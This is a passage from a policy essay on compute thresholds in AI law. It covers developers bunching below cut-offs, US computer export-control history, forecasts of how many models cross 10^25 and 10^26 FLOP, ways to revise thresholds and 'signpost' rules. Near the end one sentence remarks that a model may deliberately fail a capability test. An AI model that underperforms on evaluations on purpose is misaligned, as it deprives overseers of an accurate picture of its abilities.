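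Holding back on compute may cost less. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of training compute adds $100 million to a model's value, after paying for the chips. A developer that stops at 10^26 FLOP instead of 1.05 × 10^26 loses about $7 million, so stopping would be worthwhile if it avoided a duty that cost $10 million. If the duty cost $50 million, stopping would be worthwhile for every developer planning to use less than about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Heavier duties should therefore produce more bunching at the threshold.

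Chip export controls provide a real example from the AI industry. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that speed reduced from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and its computing speed unchanged. The A800 was legal and kept most of what made the A100 useful for training AI. The government rewrote the rule a year later.

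AI developers could respond to a training threshold in a similar way, by shifting effort to whatever the threshold doesn't count. The threshold would then become a worse guide to capability partly because the law uses it. But models can also fall below a threshold for reasons unrelated to the law. Anthropic's statement that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP is poor evidence of bunching, because the company gave no totals and has good commercial reasons to build smaller, cheaper models.

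A regulator will also find bunching much harder to detect in AI than in France, where economists could study many thousands of firms. Only a few dozen developers train models anywhere near the legal lines. If one model would fall just below a line on average, chance alone would put three or more there about 8% of the time. The regulator would learn more by asking each developer close to the line for its training plans and records than by looking for a pattern in the totals.

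Lawmakers can reduce the incentive by making the duties grow in smaller steps. SB 53 partly does this, since a small company that crosses 10^26 FLOP takes on only the lighter duties. But a company that already earns more than $500 million takes on all the duties at once, and most of the companies that train the largest models earn that much. In 2019, France instead delayed the duties tied to certain staff thresholds until a firm had stayed above the threshold for five years in a row. This gives a growing firm time to adjust, but with a similar delay, an AI model could be obsolete before its developer had any duties.

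## Revising the number as the technology moves

Governments have had to update computing thresholds before. Through the 1990s, the United States required a licence to export fast computers to countries such as China, India and Russia, whose armed forces might use them to design weapons. The cut-off was set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of hardware speed, not training compute. As ordinary computers got faster, the government had to keep raising the cut-off to avoid requiring licences for office computers.

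### Computer export controls

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, counts seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002. Together they raised the cut-off nearly a thousandfold in eight years, doubling it about every ten months.

| Date | Licence needed for China, India, Russia and similar countries |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, from 2,000 for military ones |
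| August 2000 | Above 28,000 MTOPS |
| Just before January 2002 | Above 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | Above 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | Above 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

The January 2002 increase relied on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. In August 2001, an industry group had asked for a higher limit. The president's report to Congress predicted that by early 2002 ten named companies would be selling servers that used 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors and ran at close to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted the companies and found that by May only one, Unisys, was making them. Some of the others saw no market for such a powerful machine. The Commerce Department had not done a formal study of foreign supply. Its officials said this was because industry had already made its case informally.

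Congress had tried to prevent this kind of mistake. A defence law for 1998 required the president to report on three things before changing the cut-off: whether foreign companies sold comparable computers, all the military uses of the computers that would no longer need a licence, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO found the reports inadequate in 2000, 2002 and 2006, but the cut-off went up each time. The law apparently did not block a change when the report was poor.

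The measure was also failing. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes how people could link ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit on a single machine. Government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS had become an outdated and invalid way to decide which computers needed a licence. The State Department thought clusters made control of fast computers ineffective, but a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine.

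GAO recommended a panel of experts in December 2000. Commerce convened one in 2004, and the new measure took effect in April 2006. In the meantime the president raised the cut-off almost sevenfold, still measuring it in MTOPS.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains the replacement. The old formula counted simple operations that cheap chips had become very good at, so it could overstate a computer's scientific performance by up to a factor of two. The new one counts only high-precision arithmetic and multiplies it by 0.9 for vector processors, which are specialised chips that work on long lists of numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other chips. A vector machine therefore reaches the 0.75 cut-off at about 0.83 trillion operations a second, and a cluster of ordinary chips reaches it at 2.5 trillion. The bureau,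 part of the Commerce Department, calls the 0.3 a rough approximation.

The new measure was better, but its cut-off was no easier to justify. GAO reported in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that it could not determine why the agencies had chosen 0.75 over the other levels they had considered, because nobody had written down the steps. Of the 29 computers Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need a licence under the new threshold. The Defense Department replied that a full list of military uses was impractical and that computers become obsolete within three to six years. GAO answered that a computer too old to be useful to the US government could still be useful to another country's weapons designers.

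The agencies also forgot to update some of the cut-offs that depended on the main one. The Bureau of Industry and Security admits that it "repeatedly overlooked" a cut-off of 500 MTOPS while it raised the main one. Another, for anti-terrorism controls, was still at 6 MTOPS in 2006, roughly the speed of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s. AI rules can avoid this by defining secondary cut-offs as fractions of the main one, as the European Commission did when it set its fallback for modified models at a third of the relevant threshold.

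### How many models will cross a fixed line

If nobody revises the AI thresholds, they will cover many more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The second and third columns count all models released by the end of the year, and the last counts only that year's new models.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
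|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The gap between 165 and 15 in the last row is partly due to 165 being a cumulative total, while 15 counts only one year's models. Subtracting the 2027 median from the 2028 median gives about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028, which is the fair figure to compare with 15. The number added each year still grows, from about 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028.

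Kumar and Manning first forecast the total compute used for AI work, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They average two estimates, 3.4-fold from an analysis of chip supply and 6.3-fold from past training runs, giving the first three times as much weight. They assume that developers will use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in the past. About 90% goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and the largest run takes between 5% and 50%. A program randomly draws models in each size group until the group's compute is used up, and repeats the whole forecast 1,000 times.

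The count in the last column stays steady largely because of these assumptions. If the largest run takes 15% of all training compute, and models within a factor of ten of it together take 90% and average 40% of its size, then there are 0.9/(0.15 × 0.4) = 15 such models, however large the total becomes. The count would change if more or fewer companies could afford to train at the frontier.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% range. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the years they tested, and because some of the ranges are very wide. For example, the range for the number of models above 10^23 FLOP by 2023 was 36 to 128.

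The forecast may also be too low, because its data come from Epoch AI's list of notable models. A model can qualify for the list by being highly cited, expensive, popular, historically significant or the best at something. Nearly all models close to the frontier qualify, but many smaller ones don't. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 were notable. By 2028 a model at 10^25 FLOP may be as far behind the frontier as a model at 10^23 FLOP was in 2025, so the true count could be double the forecast of 165 or more.

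Other factors would lower the number of models that Europe has to regulate. Some will be available only in China, and some came out before the EU's duties began. Companies that modify other developers' models could raise the number. The Commission will need more staff in any case. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. At that staffing level, the median forecasts imply about two models per person at the end of 2026 and between four and five at the end of 2028.

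Epoch AI forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. Both forecasts use the same list, so neither independently confirms the other. For the start of 2030, Epoch expects 235 in its middle scenario, 61 if investment levels off, and 528 if AI becomes very profitable and many companies join in. Epoch counts only new training runs, so a law that treated each later version as a separate model would cover more models.

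Epoch AI's latest count includes 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that may have been. Its newest entries are from mid-2025, so it can test only the start of the forecast. A total between 33 and 55 at that point is consistent with Kumar and Manning's range of 32 to 64 for the end of the year. But Epoch inferred some models' training compute from test scores, and such estimates are typically off by a factor of about 2.2. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP may grow more slowly than in either forecast if other developers follow Anthropic, which says it trained most of its 2026 models with less than that.

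### Which way the cut-off should move

Anyone revising a compute threshold must first decide what to hold constant. Suppose a law starts with a cut-off of 10^26 FLOP and the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the slowest of the rates described earlier. To keep covering the same abilities, the cut-off has to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year over the same period, the cut-off has to rise to 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP, about 3,400 times the first figure, to keep covering roughly the same number of models.

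The two goals have different justifications. Someone worried about pathogens wants to hold the ability constant, because a virus is no less deadly when more companies can help make it. A regulator with 36 evaluators has good reason to hold the number of models constant. The EU's AI Act mixes the two goals. It tells the Commission to amend the threshold in light of better algorithms and hardware so that it reflects the state of the art. Better algorithms and hardware are mostly a reason to lower the threshold, while keeping up with the state of the art is a reason to raise it.

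### Who changes the number

| Mechanism | Who decides | How fast | On what evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | Legislature | A session or more | Whatever persuades legislators | Nobody acts, or bargaining sets the number |
| Delegated act in the EU | Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Drafting time, then three to six months | Technical evidence on algorithms and hardware | The Commission puts it off |
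| Annual recommendation in California | Department of Technology advises, legislature decides | About a year from advice to law | The department's review | Legislators ignore the advice |
| Schedule fixed in advance | Legislature, once | Automatic | A forecast made when the law passes | The forecast is wrong |
| Frontier-relative threshold | Nobody, since the largest run sets it | At the next update | Compute of the largest run | A dangerous model drops out |
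| Expiry date | Legislature, at renewal | On the date | A review, if somebody does one | Duties lapse, or renewal becomes a formality |

A legislature can revise a law quickly for reasons unrelated to the technology, as New York did. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the RAISE Act originally covered distilled models and had a cost threshold of $100 million. In March 2026 the state removed both to match California's wording, although the distillation provision addressed one of the main ways around a compute threshold. Illinois and a bipartisan draft in the US House also use California's threshold of 10^26. If that number is wrong, each legislature that copied it will have to correct it separately.

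In Europe, the Commission can revise the number by delegated act, without a new law, but the process has still been slow. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change by April, and the EU's July amendments left the threshold at 10^25.

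**California's annual recommendation** is slower still. The Department of Technology's first recommendation is due in January 2027, and a law based on it would normally take effect a year later. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, a figure that was right when recommended would by then be three times too high. The department could allow for the delay by recommending the figure it expects to be right when the law takes effect.

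Others have proposed revisions to the American number without waiting for the department. Anthropic's draft federal bill would use 10^25 FLOP. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Experts could then respond to new evidence without a vote in Congress, but the companies the federal center consulted would have a strong interest in the result, as companies did in 2001.

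**A schedule** changes the threshold without further decisions. A law might lower it threefold every January. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability actually falls sixfold a year, the threshold will be 8 times too high after three years. A fixed threshold would be 216 times too high, so even a poor schedule is better than none. But if progress in algorithms stops, the schedule will lower the threshold 27-fold over the same three years for no good reason and bring in many start-ups. A legislature could limit this error by letting the agency pause the schedule if it publishes its evidence.

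An expiry date is meant to make the legislature review the number, but the date matters less than what happens if the legislature doesn't act. If the whole law lapses, opponents only have to delay its renewal. Under SB 1047, by contrast, the old compute figure would have stayed in force until an agency replaced it. A third option is to let only the number expire, so a cut-off of 10^26 would drop to 10^25 unless the legislature or agency confirmed it. Companies with models between the two figures would then want the review to happen on time.

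### Thresholds tied to the frontier

A frontier-relative threshold updates automatically. In the version Kumar and Manning describe, a regulator looks up the largest existing model at the start of each quarter and covers any model trained that quarter with at least a tenth as much compute. Developers would know the cut-off at the start of the quarter, though it might change during a long training run.

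A cut-off set at a tenth of the largest training run causes trouble when the frontier moves. Suppose the largest run is 10^27 FLOP, so the cut-off is 10^26 FLOP. A company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP that gives expert help with pathogens, and publishes its weights. The company has to monitor how people misuse the model and report what it finds. A year later, a rival trains a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which raises the cut-off to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the law applies the new cut-off to existing models, the first company's duties end, even though its model is as dangerous as before and more people have had time to learn how to misuse it.

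Supporters of the approach can reply that an older model matters less once better ones exist. This is plausible in cybersecurity, where defenders may use the newest models to find and fix flaws that an older one could exploit. It is much less plausible in biology, because a better model doesn't immediately put vaccines and hospital beds in place. The older model may also be easier to misuse if anyone can download it while the newer one stays behind its developer's filters. The Defense Department and GAO had the same disagreement about obsolete computers in 2006, and GAO had the better argument, because the concern is what the user can do with the machine.

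One fix is to keep regulating a model once it has crossed the threshold. The number of regulated models would then grow, but more slowly than with a fixed threshold. The yearly medians for 2025 to 2028 add up to about 60 models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, compared with about 142 new models above 10^25 FLOP. This rule would still exempt a new model that has the same dangerous ability as a regulated one but used less than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

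A better solution is to use the two kinds of threshold for different duties. A regulator that wants to examine new models early can tie its testing duty to the frontier, because older models have already been tested. Safeguards against a model helping with pathogens should depend on whether the model has that ability, and stay in force for as long as it does.

The number of models near the frontier may not stay steady either. In Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030, the number of notable models that year with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute is 11 if trends continue, 3 if only one or two developers keep up the spending, and 56 if many do. A single huge run could also raise the cut-off enough to exempt almost everybody else, whether or not it produced a good model. And if the largest runs stopped growing while algorithms kept improving, the cut-off would stay the same and miss more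 capable models each year, as a fixed one does.

### Signposts agreed in advance

Water managers face a similar problem when they plan flood defences without knowing how fast the sea will rise. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for such decisions and illustrates it with the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. For each measure, such as a higher dike, planners identify the conditions under which it would no longer be adequate. They then work out which measures could replace it, choose signposts to monitor, and set the values at which they will switch. This lets them agree on what to do at a given sea level without agreeing on when the sea will reach it.

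The method suits AI experts, who are better at describing a dangerous development than at dating it. A compute threshold stops doing its job when models below it can do what the law is meant to control. Experts can say in words what that would look like, and a regulator can turn the description into a rule before anybody knows which company it will affect. For a law with a 10^26 FLOP cut-off, one such rule might be:

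- **Sign:** A model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP knows enough virology to coach a beginner.
- **Evidence:** Every three months a government laboratory gives an unpublished virology exam to the ten models below the cut-off that do best on a cheap public test. The sign has appeared if a model scores at least 45%, the average for practising virologists in the earlier example, and a second laboratory confirms the result.
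- **Response:** The cut-off for mandatory testing falls to half of that model's training compute. Whether a model needs safeguards still depends on harder tests.
- **Deadline:** The agency publishes the confirmed result within 30 days. The new cut-off applies 60 days later, unless the agency gives written reasons for rejecting it.

If the model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the new cut-off is half that, 10^25. Anthropic's draft has the same figure, but here it comes from an observation that anyone can dispute. The halving allows for further gains in efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, another developer could match the model with half the compute after about seven and a half months, well after the new cut-off takes effect. The agency would need the power to ask developers below the cut-off how much compute they used, because they otherwise have no duty to report it.

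Raising the cut-off takes far more evidence than lowering it, because one model that passes the exam shows that the cut-off is too high, while one failure is only weak evidence about other models. If n models all fail, up to about 3/n of similar models could still pass, at 95% confidence. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026. Even if all of them failed, up to about 6% of such models might be able to pass. If each of those carried a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster, the expected loss would be up to about $6 million per model tested, so a $1 million test could still be worth its cost.

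The deadline matters because governments can ignore warnings and reports. American officials knew by 2000 that MTOPS no longer worked, but nothing obliged them to replace it. In the example, the cut-off changes unless the agency objects publicly, so the agency can't keep the old number by doing nothing.

Signposts will probably work less well for AI than for flood defences. Sea level rises slowly and measuring it doesn't change it, whereas AI abilities can appear abruptly and a model may deliberately fail a test. A list of signposts also covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. The law could therefore let an expert panel report unlisted dangers, and could require the agency to respond within 30 days, with reasons if it decides not to act.
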